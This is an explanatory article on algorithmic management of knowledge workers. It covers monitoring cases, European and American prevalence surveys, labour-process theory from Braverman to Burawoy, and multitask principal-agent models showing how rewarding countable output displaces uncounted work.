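# Algorithmic management of knowledge workers: measured output, low-value work and alienation

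## What algorithmic management is and how it reached office work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, evaluate or discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of a human manager. It is most familiar from delivery driving and warehouses, but it now reaches a good deal of office and professional work too. Kantor and Sundaram's *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* (2022), a New York Times investigation, describes a case at UnitedHealth Group, the American health insurer. Jessica Hornig, a social worker in Rhode Island, supervised two dozen social workers and therapists at the company, whose patients had drug addictions and other serious problems. By Hornig's account, the team's laptops marked people "idle" when they stopped typing for more than a short while, as they did whenever they sat with a patient or visited a treatment facility. Performance evaluations then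 rated each social worker from 1 to 5 on time spent digitally engaged, and the rating affected pay. The team spent hours every week piecing together alternate records. A spokesman for Optum, a UnitedHealth division, said that the company considered several factors and that no single measure could fully assess anyone's performance.

Hornig's staff were knowledge workers, people whose job is mainly to produce or apply information and judgement, as analysts, programmers and lawyers do. UnitedHealth judged them partly by a metric, a number that stands in for the value of work. The metric was time at the keyboard. Measuring it required electronic monitoring, which means using technology to record what workers do, such as their keystrokes, calls or time online. All of this can be done with a timer and a spreadsheet, without artificial intelligence.

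Researchers define algorithmic management differently, and the definition greatly affects the statistics. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) uses the term for any software that fully or partially automates tasks traditionally done by human managers, and its survey includes tools that only collect data about workers. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, treats monitoring as separate and uses "algorithmic management" only for programmed procedures that coordinate people's work.

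### The four steps

A complete algorithmic management system records workers' activity, scores it, compares workers by their scores, and attaches consequences to the result, though many employers carry out only the earlier steps.

Employers can now record work cheaply and in detail. They can capture a worker's location, keystrokes per minute, the length and content of phone calls, and the tone and pitch of conversations with customers, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). ESW Capital, a Texas group of business software companies, went further with its remote staff, using a tracker that photographed each worker's face and screen at an unpredictable moment in every ten-minute interval of the day.

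Scoring requires someone to decide what each activity is worth. Allina Health, a nonprofit in Minnesota, gave its hospice chaplains "productivity points". A visit to a dying patient earned as little as one point, taking part in a funeral earned one and three-quarters, and a phone call to grieving relatives earned a quarter. A funeral was therefore worth seven phone calls, a ratio set by the employer rather than by anything in the work itself. Each morning chaplains entered the points they expected to earn, and each evening software calculated whether they had met their goals.

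Comparison can be private or public. Some radiologists see scoreboards showing their "inactivity" time and how their output compares with their colleagues'. CoStar, a real estate data company, put monthly rankings of individual output on screens in the office. Ranking also holds people to a standard that, unlike a fixed quota, rises when everyone speeds up. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024) opens with a worker's post describing this among warehouse, delivery and call-centre staff. The worker writes that people give up quality and safety to improve their times, and then compete against expectations that are less realistic than before.

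Tracking can directly affect pay. Carol Kraemer, a finance executive who earned $200 an hour under ESW's tracker, could lose ten minutes' pay (about $33) if the camera caught a pause. She said it took 55 or 60 hours at the computer to get 40 hours counted. The consequences are usually less automatic. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, told the Associated Press that the clinic tracked the length of calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why each patient took so long (ABC News, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, 2026). A person still did the evaluating, using these times. In *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022) think some human role like this is unavoidable in ordinary workplaces, since people have to set the rules and deal with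 the exceptions.

### What office records leave out

Office software produces most of the raw material as a by-product. The usual records, with their gaps, are these:

| Record | What software can log | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and activity status | Time signed in, keyboard and mouse use, idle minutes | Thinking, reading on paper, talking in person |
| Messages and email | Number, timing, recipients, sometimes the text | Whether the exchange settled anything |
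| Calls and meetings | Number, length, sometimes content and tone | Why a call ran long: an interpreter, a frightened patient |
| Documents | Files opened, edits, pages produced | Whether the document was right, and whether anyone used it |
| Code changes | Saved changes, lines added and removed, author, date | Design, advice to colleagues, the bad idea that someone stopped early |
| AI queries | Number of prompts, spending, tokens (the units of text by which providers meter use) | Whether the answer was correct or helped with the task |

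Kraemer's case is an example of the first row. The system did not record time spent doing calculations on paper, reading printouts or thinking, and that time had to be approved as "manual time". Mentoring the dozen or so people on the finance team didn't always leave a digital trace either. Monitoring can also overcount work. Linda Eusebi worked from home on insurance letters for UnitedHealth, and her computer sometimes got stuck in "idle" mode overnight, which threw off the figures that helped set her pay. Managers knew about the fault but could not fix it, so they reminded staff to jiggle their mice during meetings and training sessions. The log would then have shown computer activity from people who were listening to somebody talk.

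### Why knowledge work is hard to measure

Better sensors might close some of these gaps, but much of the difficulty comes from the work itself. A microphone in the treatment facility would have shown that Hornig's staff were working, though it would also have intruded on the patients' privacy.

The value of knowledge work often appears late. A lawyer's performance review may come years before a dispute shows whether a clause they drafted was any good, if a dispute ever comes. The value is also spread across people. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, points out that mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions are hard to measure, so algorithmic evaluations leave them out and may underrate the people who provide them. The paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often this happens, though Kraemer's experience fits it.

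Judgement poses a different problem, because good judgement sometimes produces very little output. An analyst who talks a company out of a bad acquisition in one paragraph has done more for it than a colleague who files forty pages in support, but the colleague ranks higher by page count. Someone who knows the business has to read both documents to catch the mistake, which is the managerial work the software was supposed to save. Ryan Fuller, a former vice president for workplace intelligence at Microsoft, told Kantor and Sundaram that in this era of measurement "we don't know what we should be measuring".

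Employers count what they can, and a rough proxy may be tolerable until it becomes a target. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997, in an essay on the auditing of British universities. Kraemer's case was a small example, since Kraemer sometimes resorted to mindless busywork to accumulate clicks. Critics add that this kind of work breeds alienation, the separation of workers from control over their work, from its product and purpose, and from other people.

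### From platforms to offices

Baiocco and colleagues see algorithmic management as a continuation of old trends. Bureaucracy already ran on written procedures, and scientific management, the early twentieth-century movement that timed and standardised manual tasks, already took decisions about pace away from workers. The difference now is the volume of data that computers can collect and process. Employers still face the old problem of turning the working time they have bought into actual work.

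Algorithmic management developed most fully on digital labour platforms, the apps and websites that distribute rides, deliveries and freelance tasks. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes a survey in which three-quarters of the online platform workers surveyed in Europe reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and half reported surveillance of their screens.

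Algorithmic management's move from platforms to salaried-style office work is easy to trace in at least one case. Crossover, a firm founded in 2014 that hired and managed ESW's workers, adapted its tracker from an existing one. That earlier tracker is now part of Upwork, a freelance marketplace whose own time-tracking feature takes screenshots in every ten-minute billing window. Supervisors at ESW had reasons to like Crossover's tracker, as they discovered people using bots to mimic typing, programming for other businesses on company time, and subcontracting their assignments to lower-paid workers.

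Other offices acquired the means to monitor workers unintentionally. Microsoft Teams, introduced in 2017, showed who was "active" and who was "away". Salesforce, a sales and customer service program, logged emails sent and calls made. Financial firms had installed monitoring software for compliance reasons, but it also showed how employees spent their time. The idea of using these records to judge productivity came later.

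The Covid-19 pandemic sped up the spread of algorithmic management to office work, as employers who could no longer see their staff bought tools to monitor them at home. Some kept the tools after staff returned to the office. Others made monitoring a condition of remote work. In June 2022, for example, New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority offered engineers and other staff one remote day a week if they agreed to constant productivity tracking.

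### How common it is

Estimates run from about a tenth of workers to nine-tenths of firms. Most of that spread comes from who answered and what counted, so the definitions matter more than usual here. (Vendors of monitoring software publish figures as well, but they have an interest in large ones.)

The highest estimates of how common algorithmic management is come from employers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which summarises the survey by Milanez and colleagues, reports answers from more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Managers said whether their firm had any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States 90% said yes, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes programs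 that allocate work schedules. The figures for evaluation tools, which set targets, reward or sanction performance, or maintain a leaderboard, are a better guide to how many firms score their workers. These tools are used by 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a trade union body's summary of the same survey, reports that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan. These are shares of firms, so a company that scores one department counts the same as a company that scores everybody.

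Workers give lower figures. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, report a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, carried out for the European Commission in late 2024 and early 2025. Among employees, 37% said that their employer digitally monitors their working hours and 36% their entry, exit or movements. The forms closest to office work were rarer:

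- internet use, 14%
- calls or emails, 12%
- keystrokes, screens or documents, 11%

In the survey, 12% of workers said an automatic system ranks them on a leaderboard or dashboard, and 13% said one awards them points, prizes or similar rewards. About 9% have their computer activity monitored and are also evaluated automatically. This combination is most common in finance and insurance, and the survey did not link it to markedly worse working conditions.

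These European figures are probably too low for the kind of case Hornig and Duong describe. People can only report monitoring they know about, and roughly half of respondents said their employer had explicitly informed them of its practices. The questions on algorithmic management covered systems that act "with little or no human input", so respondents might not have counted a manager who opens a report on call lengths before an appraisal.

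American workers report more monitoring. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, draws on a July 2024 survey of 1,273 people. About 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, most often of their work phones, tablets or computers. Between 27% and 45% reported cameras, productivity tracking or location tracking, depending on the type. Rates were similar across levels of education and pay, which is the best evidence here that monitoring in the United States no longer mainly affects blue-collar workers. They varied much more by employer size, from 43% in organisations with fewer than ten workers to 88% in those with 1,000 or more. The sample is small, and workers may miss software that runs silently or report software that isn't there.

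It is harder to establish whether the practice is still growing. 2026 articles by Knowable Magazine and the Associated Press describe an expansion driven by AI, even though a 2025 research review cited by Knowable Magazine found little evidence that electronic surveillance improves performance. Neither article gives a representative count over time. In a 2022 pilot survey by the Commission's researchers, more than 10% of German workers and almost 20% of Spanish workers had their shifts or working time allocated automatically. In the 2024–25 survey, the shares were 23% and 32%. Some of that rise may come from differences between the pilot and the full survey, and automatic rostering is very different from scoring a social worker's keystrokes.

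## How labour-process theory explains control over office work

An employer who hires a clerk for forty hours a week still has to get the clerk to do the work in that time. Labour-process theory, a branch of sociology that grew out of Karl Marx's analysis of the factory, starts from this problem. The labour process is how an employer turns the working time it has bought into actual work, and researchers in this tradition treat much of the history of management as a series of attempts to do that reliably.

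Harry Braverman revived the subject with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), in which he argued that the worker sells "not an agreed amount of labor, but the power to labor" for an agreed time. An employer who buys a machine can calculate in advance what it will add to the cost of each unit. The employer can't do this for hours of human work, because what they yield depends on the worker's state of mind, the equipment and the supervision. Early industrialists tried to avoid this problem by buying finished goods. They sent materials to people's homes and paid by the piece, or let skilled workers hire their own helpers. Materials went missing, quality varied and, most importantly for Braverman, the employer could not change how anyone did the work.

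Written contracts don't settle how much effort employees owe. Nichols (1980), in *Capital and Labour*, recounts an example that the sociologist W. Baldamus published in 1961. An agreement in the boot and shoe trade required employees to use their skill "to the best advantage and fullest capacity", and Baldamus asked who could define capacity, fullest or otherwise. Office contracts are often even vaguer. ESW Capital's camera checks on staff such as Carol Kraemer look like an attempt to avoid this problem by paying only for minutes when staff appeared to be working.

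### Braverman: taking the planning out of the job

Braverman thought that employers gain control by separating the planning of work from its execution. His model was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind scientific management, who began studying the machinist's trade in 1880. A machinist turning metal on a lathe had to choose the speed, the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and more. Taylor counted twelve variables and tested them for 26 years, recording between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments. His team condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step, and machinists had to follow it instead of their own judgement. Taylor said the full benefit would come only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines.

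Braverman argued that mental work did not protect employees from control, because employers could divide it by the same rule as manual work. The book's evidence comes largely from keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards for early computers. Employers could track their output with stroke counters. An executive at a large insurance company said that it recorded each operator's productivity and fired those who lagged, though it did not generally mention the records. Henry Gunders, who worked in the management advisory arm of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse and so was not a disinterested source, estimated that an unmeasured office ran at 50 to 60% efficiency and that measurement alone would raise output by 20 to 30%. Standard Oil of Ohio gave the practice another name because the words "work measurement" irritated staff.

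Braverman's account of deskilling describes clerks much better than it describes lawyers or social workers. Hornung (2025), in *Reconstitution of Labor Process Analysis for Algorithmic Management and Platform Work*, explains that some of Braverman's followers took deskilling to be a universal feature of capitalist work, but later studies showed it to be only one way of cutting costs and tightening control. Employers sometimes raise skills instead, particularly where the work is complex. Braverman also deliberately left out what workers thought and did about these changes, which much of the later theory covers.

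### Friedman and Edwards: several kinds of control

Andrew Friedman, a Marxist economist, argued in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that employers have two broad strategies for controlling workers. One is direct control, which Minotakis (2026), in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, associates with close supervision, strict discipline and the constant threat of unemployment. The other is responsible autonomy, in which workers organise their own routines and the employer relies on their initiative. Thompson (2018), in *Evaluation of deskilling thesis*, gives the example of teachers, who differ in how they teach, mark and give feedback. Friedman expected firms to offer this freedom mainly to workers they could not easily replace.

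Most knowledge workers have, or used to have, what Friedman called responsible autonomy. UnitedHealth combined this with his other strategy, direct control, in managing Jessica Hornig's team. The social workers still decided how to help a patient, while the company scored their time at the keyboard. Software makes this combination cheap because nobody has to supervise the worker in person, and it lets an employer monitor hours closely without knowing much about the job.

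In *Contested Terrain* (1979), the American economist Richard Edwards divided control into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. Under simple control, a boss or foreman does all three in person. Under technical control, machinery does much of the directing, as when an assembly line sets the pace. Bureaucratic control, which was the norm in large offices for decades, works through job descriptions, written rules, supervisors' appraisals and the prospect of promotion.

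*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) surveys how workers have contested each system of control. On assembly lines, they sabotaged machines and collectively held back effort. Under bureaucratic rules, they turned to humour, cynicism, workarounds and pro forma compliance, or following the letter of a rule but not its purpose. Pro forma compliance is already close to gaming, which means raising a metric without doing the work it is meant to represent.

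### Burawoy and the game of meeting the quota

The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago-area engine plant in the 1970s, wanted to know why the operators worked as hard as they did. The plant paid a bonus for output above 100% of a set rate, and operators turned earning it into a game they called "making out". Each operator picked a personal target. Some were content with 125%, while others were in a foul mood if they fell below 140%, the ceiling that everyone recognised. Foremen helped operators reach their targets, and also helped them hold output down when they thought a rate was impossible.

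*Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Burawoy's book about the plant, argues that playing the game produced consent to its rules. Operators competed for the easier machines and turned on colleagues who went over the ceiling, so friction that might have arisen between workers and managers arose among the workers instead. Winning also relieved the boredom, and Burawoy thought this bound workers and managers together more than the money did. In an interview, *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (Social Science Space), he said that the issue had been "not to coerce people to work hard but to organize their consent". Similarly, Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, found that Amazon warehouse workers' tricks against the tracking system could express resistance and consent at once.

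Minotakis doubts that the idea transfers intact to algorithmic management. Burawoy's operators knew the rates. Food-delivery couriers also play games, such as waiting near a popular restaurant, but they have to guess how the app allocates orders, and sudden changes in pay make them angry. Burawoy's plant also operated when unions were strong and jobs were secure. In *Manufacturing Consent revisited*, Burawoy (2012) admitted that he had not anticipated the political offensive against American unions under Ronald Reagan, which made the threat of dismissal central to many jobs again. Minotakis concludes that consent and coercion now form a "precarious continuum".

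Minotakis's paper is a conference talk that relies on studies of couriers and warehouses, and the contrast between open and hidden rules only partly fits offices. The hospice chaplains at Allina Health knew how many points a funeral was worth, and Kraemer knew how the tracker worked. Kraemer's problem was that good work brought no bonus. An operator in Burawoy's plant earned one for a good day, whereas Kraemer worked extra hours just to receive ordinary pay. A system that can only reduce pay is poor at winning workers' consent, even when its rules are clear.

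### Six mechanisms of algorithmic control

Kellogg and colleagues took Edwards's three tasks and reviewed research across several disciplines to see how employers now use algorithms for each. They identified two mechanisms per task. These examples from their review involve office work or something near it:

| Task | Mechanism | What the employer uses software to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | Limit what workers can see or do | Upwork sent warnings to freelancers who typed words such as "Skype" or "phone" to a client, to keep the work on its platform |
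| Directing | Recommending | Steer workers towards the choice the employer prefers | A telecommunications company used machine learning to guide its salespeople's choice of customers |
| Evaluating | Recording | Log behaviour in detail, often in real time | Klick Health, a Canadian healthcare consultancy, calculated average task times and alerted managers when a project appeared to be going off track |
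| Evaluating | Rating | Combine data and opinions into a score | One company gave contractors a "kharma" score based on ratings by managers, peers and clients, and on budgets and deadlines |
| Disciplining | Replacing | Remove workers and find substitutes quickly | Upwork closed the accounts of freelancers who regularly submitted proposals and won no projects |
| Disciplining | Rewarding | Give out rewards as the work happens | One employer showed sales as a basketball game on large office screens, with warm leads as "layups" and cold calls as "jump shots" |

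In the telecommunications case, the salespeople depended on commission, but the system's recommendations often contradicted their own judgement of which customers were promising, and they could not see what the recommendations were based on. They only pretended to comply, and the conflict ended when the company fired many of them. If the system had shown its reasons, the two sides could at least have argued about the customers.

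Algorithmic recommendations can also help workers notice things they would probably miss, without putting anyone's pay at stake. Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to decide which messages needed attention first. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Moving such messages up the queue cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39.

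The basketball screens resemble Burawoy's game, except that managers designed them. The operators in the engine plant invented "making out" themselves and chose their own targets. Kellogg and colleagues cite critics who call games designed by managers "mandatory fun".

According to Kellogg and colleagues, all six mechanisms differ from older bureaucratic control because algorithms can draw on more of a worker's behaviour, respond immediately, use input from several people and be opaque. An annual appraisal does none of the first three, although many appraisals have been opaque. The degree of automation varies a lot. Upwork could end a freelancer's access by closing an account, whereas a person usually decides whether to dismiss salaried staff, even when metrics contribute to the decision.

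### What monitored office workers report

The longest run of evidence on monitored office work comes from call centres. In 1998 the British economists Sue Fernie and David Metcalf compared call centres to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Peter Bain and Phil Taylor replied in 2000 that the comparison overstated management's control, because workers found ways to resist and managers applied the rules inconsistently. Later research found that surveillance tends to intensify resistance.

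Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, updated this literature with 34 interviews from 2022 and early 2023. Of these, 22 were with workers in Britain, at the telecoms company BT and the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, and 12 were with Teleperformance workers in Greece. One BT worker, given the pseudonym Shane, described advisers who began with 10 or 11 targets and ended up with 14 to 16. The system timed each call, the notes written afterwards and the wait before the next call. It also checked whether people took their breaks exactly on time.

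The measurements changed what advisers did on the phone. Grace, at BT, described hurrying customers because of the clock, and Luca, in Greece, said that "you are meant to please the system" rather than help the caller. Some of the control was self-defeating. Rhys knew nearly all of BT's processes by heart but still had to follow the mandatory scripts, which lengthened calls that the company wanted short. Workers responded by turning cameras away, putting heavy objects on the keyboard or moving the mouse every few minutes.

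The interviewees tended to attribute the pressure they felt to the people using the software rather than to the software itself. Eleni, in Greece, said it came from the supervisor and "not from a computer". Rhys said that managers changed which statistics they watched, sometimes out of boredom. Automatic timing of breaks mattered a great deal when a supervisor enforced it to the minute, but very little otherwise. The researchers recruited partly through union contacts, and many of the BT interviewees were union members, which may have inclined them to see the matter as a conflict with management. But the Greek interviewees, nearly all of them migrants recruited through personal networks, gave similar accounts.

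Managers may be to blame, but so is the technology, because it gives a hostile manager material to use. Sian, at BT, had heard from someone senior in human resources that managers who wanted a person out would find some way to do it on the system. The same interviews also contain much that fits Burawoy's idea of consent. Paul, in Greece, said that no one even imagined working without constant measurement. Nick, at BT, said that everyone "learns how to play the game", by which he meant learning not to worry. This is a much more detached game than Burawoy's "making out".

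Call-centre work is repetitive and easy to time, so it is a favourable case for anyone who wants to find tight control. Ou, Weng and Koch (2025), in *A Field Study of Algorithmic Control in Knowledge Work*, looked at professional jobs, with 68 interviews about organisations that evaluate their knowledge workers algorithmically. They report three effects:

- Standard measures made evaluation fairer, but complying with them took effort.
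- The measures missed part of the job.
- They favoured short-term productivity over long-term growth.

Labour-process theory, which is built on conflict between employers and workers, gives little reason to expect the gain in fairness. A common standard can protect people from a supervisor's favouritism, and BT workers complained that they lacked this protection when managers chose their own statistics. Ou and colleagues want managers to be free to override the algorithm when it penalises innovation. That would give managers back their discretion, and with it the variation between managers that Dencik and colleagues found. Interviews of this kind show how scoring can affect professionals, but they can't establish how often it does.

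### Does the theory fit people who keep their discretion?

Braverman's version of labour-process theory fits knowledge workers badly, because employers can't measure a lawyer's judgement, or at least none had managed to by 1974. Friedman's version fits much better, but it treats both close monitoring and freedom as control, so it is hard to say what an employer could do that would count against the theory. The narrower questions of who sets the goals and who sees the data are more useful.

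Alizadeh, Doerr and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Digital Cage to Digital Compass* that earlier research focused on coercion and neglected what they call algorithmic self-control, in which people use the measurements to steer their own work. Whether this helps depends on how the system is set up, including whether workers choose their goals and whether the data stay with them. A programmer who privately tracks hours of uninterrupted work has quite a different job from one whose manager sees the same chart, even though both use the same software.

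AI tools that support workers may later be used to control them. Fox School of Business' *From worker empowerment to managerial control* describes research by Detmar Straub and colleagues on a Chinese firm that introduced AI tools to support its salespeople, then gradually began using them to monitor and displace those workers. Employers can also gain control without intending to. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski (2024) examined a case in which managers were not aiming at a surveillance regime, yet knowledge became centralised and workers lost power. This is the separation of planning from execution that Braverman described, but without Taylor's deliberate design.

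By contrast, Kellogg and colleagues describe a digital marketing agency whose managers talked employees through the data recorded about them, which reduced stress and encouraged learning. They conclude that neither the technology nor the type of work determines how an employer uses algorithmic control. Vidal's *The forces of production, lean production and management*, which draws on a study of 31 American manufacturers, makes the more basic criticism that production techniques are partly independent of the power relations between employers and workers. If that is right, some office measurement exists to coordinate large projects and would continue even without conflict over effort.

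### Why would a firm pay for useless output?

Output that nobody needs is harder for labour-process theory to explain. The theory holds that employers control workers to get profitable work out of paid hours, so by its account a firm that rewards its analysts for unread reports is defeating its own purpose.

Braverman recorded one large exception. The United States had about 2.75 million secretaries in 1970, and Braverman thought that assigning them to individual managers had become very wasteful. The practice saved money at first, because a secretary's hour cost far less than a manager's. Then a personal secretary became a mark of rank, and even department heads with no other staff had one. Top managers hesitated to end the practice until the expense threatened the balance sheet, because such privileges helped to secure the loyalty of the lower managers through whom they controlled everybody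 else. A firm may therefore tolerate waste that holds its chain of command together, and a department head whose standing depends on the number of reports filed has a similar reason not to reduce that number.

Control also creates low-value output directly, because managers who supervise from a distance need records. Braverman wrote that a "paper replica of production" brings new occupations into being "in the flow of paper" (quoted in The Next Layer's review of *Labor and Monopoly Capital*). The alternate records that Hornig's team kept did nothing for a patient, and Ou and colleagues' compliance costs are another example. In these cases the employer gets little from the output itself and is paying for the ability to check the work.

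Burawoy's game helps explain why insiders rarely stop such practices, since foremen and operators both wanted the game to continue. A former BT supervisor described directors pressing general managers, who then pressed supervisors, with a new priority every month. Managers who are judged by their team's numbers benefit when those numbers rise, even if callers get no help.

The engine plant, however, counted roughly what it sold, so an operator who made out also made engine parts, whereas an adviser who cuts a call short improves the handling time but may leave the customer's problem unsolved. Labour-process theorists have written a lot about why the employer wants the count and why people go along with it, but less about how someone divides a working day between what the employer counts and what the customer needs. Economists have modelled that division as a problem of distorted effort.

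## Why rewarding what can be counted displaces what cannot

Economists treat employment as a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it largely out of the principal's sight. In the classic model, the agent has only one task and earns a salary plus a bonus on results, which depend partly on luck. A higher bonus rate makes the agent work harder but also makes their income less certain, and a cautious person wants extra pay for that. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives the best bonus rate as 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the results, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. If luck plays no part, the rate is 1 and the agent keeps the full value of anything extra they produce.

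Employers often pay fixed wages even where they have good measures of output and their staff would respond to a bonus. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain why, and their explanation also applies to an analyst who files reports that nobody reads.

### Several tasks, one pool of attention

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker has several tasks, or one task with several sides, such as quantity and quality, and privately decides how much attention to give each. The employer sees only signals of that attention, which include random error, and some tasks give no usable signal. The wage is linear, meaning a fixed salary plus a set amount for each unit of signal. The best contract maximizes the joint surplus, which is the value of the work minus the worker's costs of effort and of bearing risk. The salary doesn't affect the size of the surplus,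 only how the two sides divide it.

A small example shows what can go wrong (all the worked numbers in this section are illustrations, not data). An analyst spends t1 hours a day writing reports, which the employer counts, and t2 hours checking that they are right, which nobody counts. The day's work is worth 4√(t1·t2) to the employer, so neither writing nor checking is worth anything without the other. The analyst's disutility from working T hours in total is ½(T − 8)². The analyst would therefore choose to work eight hours without any incentive, and each hour beyond that is more tiresome than the last.

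With a fixed wage, the analyst works eight hours and has no reason to prefer either task, so the employer can ask for four hours of each. The value is 4√16 = 16. Suppose the employer then adds a bonus of 2 for every hour of report writing. An extra hour is worth working until its cost to the analyst, T − 8, reaches 2, so the analyst works ten hours. Checking earns no bonus, so all ten hours go to reports. The analyst's score rises, but the value to the employer falls to 0.

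The size of the bonus hardly matters, since even a bonus of 0.01 would move every hour to the reports. More accurate counting would not help, because in the example the employer already counts report hours perfectly. The employer would do better to count the checking as well. A bonus of 2 on both tasks gives five hours of each, a value of 20 and a surplus of 18 after the analyst's cost of 2. The fixed wage gives a surplus of 16 with no measurement.

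Holmström and Milgrom proved the general result using the example of a home-building contractor. Home-building contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners also value courtesy, care and good advice, which they can't measure. If these unmeasured qualities are essential, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Commercial building contracts often reward punctuality, which Holmström and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers being better able to specify and check quality.

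The proof assumes, as earlier models did not, that people will willingly do some work without a bonus. If the analyst would work only when paid by the hour, the fixed wage would produce no work either.

Tasks also usually displace each other less than in the analyst's case. Holmström and Milgrom derived a formula for a teacher's bonus when tests measure pupils' basic skills but not their higher-order thinking. With a perfectly accurate test, the best bonus rate equals the value of the counted effort minus the value of the uncounted effort it displaces. If an hour of test preparation is worth 5, an hour of the other teaching is worth 6, and each extra hour of preparation displaces half an hour of the other, the best rate is 5 − 3 = 2. If it displaces a full hour, the rate is −1, and the school should discourage test preparation even though it has value. When doing one task makes the other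 easier, the best rate is higher than it would be for the counted task alone.

The model explains why fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of extra sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants have typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Franchisees have a reason to look after the long-term value of the business because they own it, whereas a 90% commission would give a salaried manager reason to neglect it. Holmström and Milgrom also argued that an employer can either reward a task or restrict whatever competes with it, and they expected home working to come with more performance-based pay. ESW Capital did both when it used camera checks on Carol Kraemer. It paid her only for minutes at the screen, which discouraged every other use of that time, including thinking on paper.

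### Measuring how far a metric is off

In the analyst's case, any bonus ruins the outcome. Most metrics are less harmful, and the economist George Baker showed how to measure the harm in papers published in 1992, 2000 and 2002. Gibbons presents a simple version of Baker's analysis with two tasks.

The worker puts effort a1 and a2 into the tasks. Together they add f1·a1 + f2·a2 to the employer's value, written f·a for short, and g1·a1 + g2·a2 to the metric, written g·a. The lists f and g can therefore differ, and a task can matter a lot to the employer and barely move the metric. The worker's cost is ½(a1² + a2²), and the bonus is b for each unit of the metric. The rest follows in a few steps:

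1. The worker raises each effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives a1 = b·g1 and a2 = b·g2.
2. The surplus is then b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g).
3. This is largest when b = (f·g)/(g·g), and the surplus at that rate is ½(f·g)²/(g·g).
4. If the employer could direct effort perfectly, the surplus would be ½(f·f).

Dividing the third result by the fourth gives the share of the best possible surplus that the metric can secure. That share is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows. Budde (2006) gives the proof in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* and credits Baker with the use of the angle. The share is 100% when the arrows point the same way, because the metric then rewards tasks in the right proportions. When they are at right angles, the metric is useless and the best bonus is zero.

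Suppose f = (1, 3) and g = (1, 0), so that the uncounted task is worth three times as much as the counted one and doesn't affect the metric. The best rate is 1. At that rate, the worker produces one unit of counted work, worth 1, at a cost of ½. The surplus is 0.5, which is 10% of the best possible surplus of 5. An employer unhappy with this might raise the rate to 3. Counted output would triple, which would look like a success on any dashboard. But the three units would be worth 3 and cost the worker 4.5, so the surplus would fall to −1.5.

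In the model, the worker can refuse a bad contract, so the employer bears the loss from wasted effort by paying a higher salary. A worker with few other options may bear the loss instead, and the employer can then gain from an arrangement that leaves the two worse off in total. Labour-process theorists would expect this, and it is one reason a bad metric can last.

Baker's approach also explains why past correlation is a poor guide to choosing a metric. A division's accounting earnings and its parent company's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a bonus on earnings still encourages managers to neglect the long term. Similarly, good analysts may have filed more reports than bad ones for years before anyone counted, but the metric's usefulness depends on what people do more of once the count affects their pay. This change in behavior is the mechanism behind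 Goodhart's law.

Gibbons takes several examples of such distortion from earlier work. H.J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, so the managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to ensure an increase. At Sears, mechanics on commission misled customers into unnecessary car repairs, and California officials prepared to close the company's repair business across the state. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to state tests to improve a performance rating, a case that Holmström and Milgrom cite. By contrast, output rose when a firm that installs car windscreens moved from salaries to piece rates. Gibbons regards this as an exception that fits the theory, because the job is narrow and easy to check.

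A pay scheme that rewards people for reaching a fixed target can also cause trouble, because it gives them no reason to continue once they have passed it. The daily points goals that Allina Health set for its hospice chaplains worked roughly this way.

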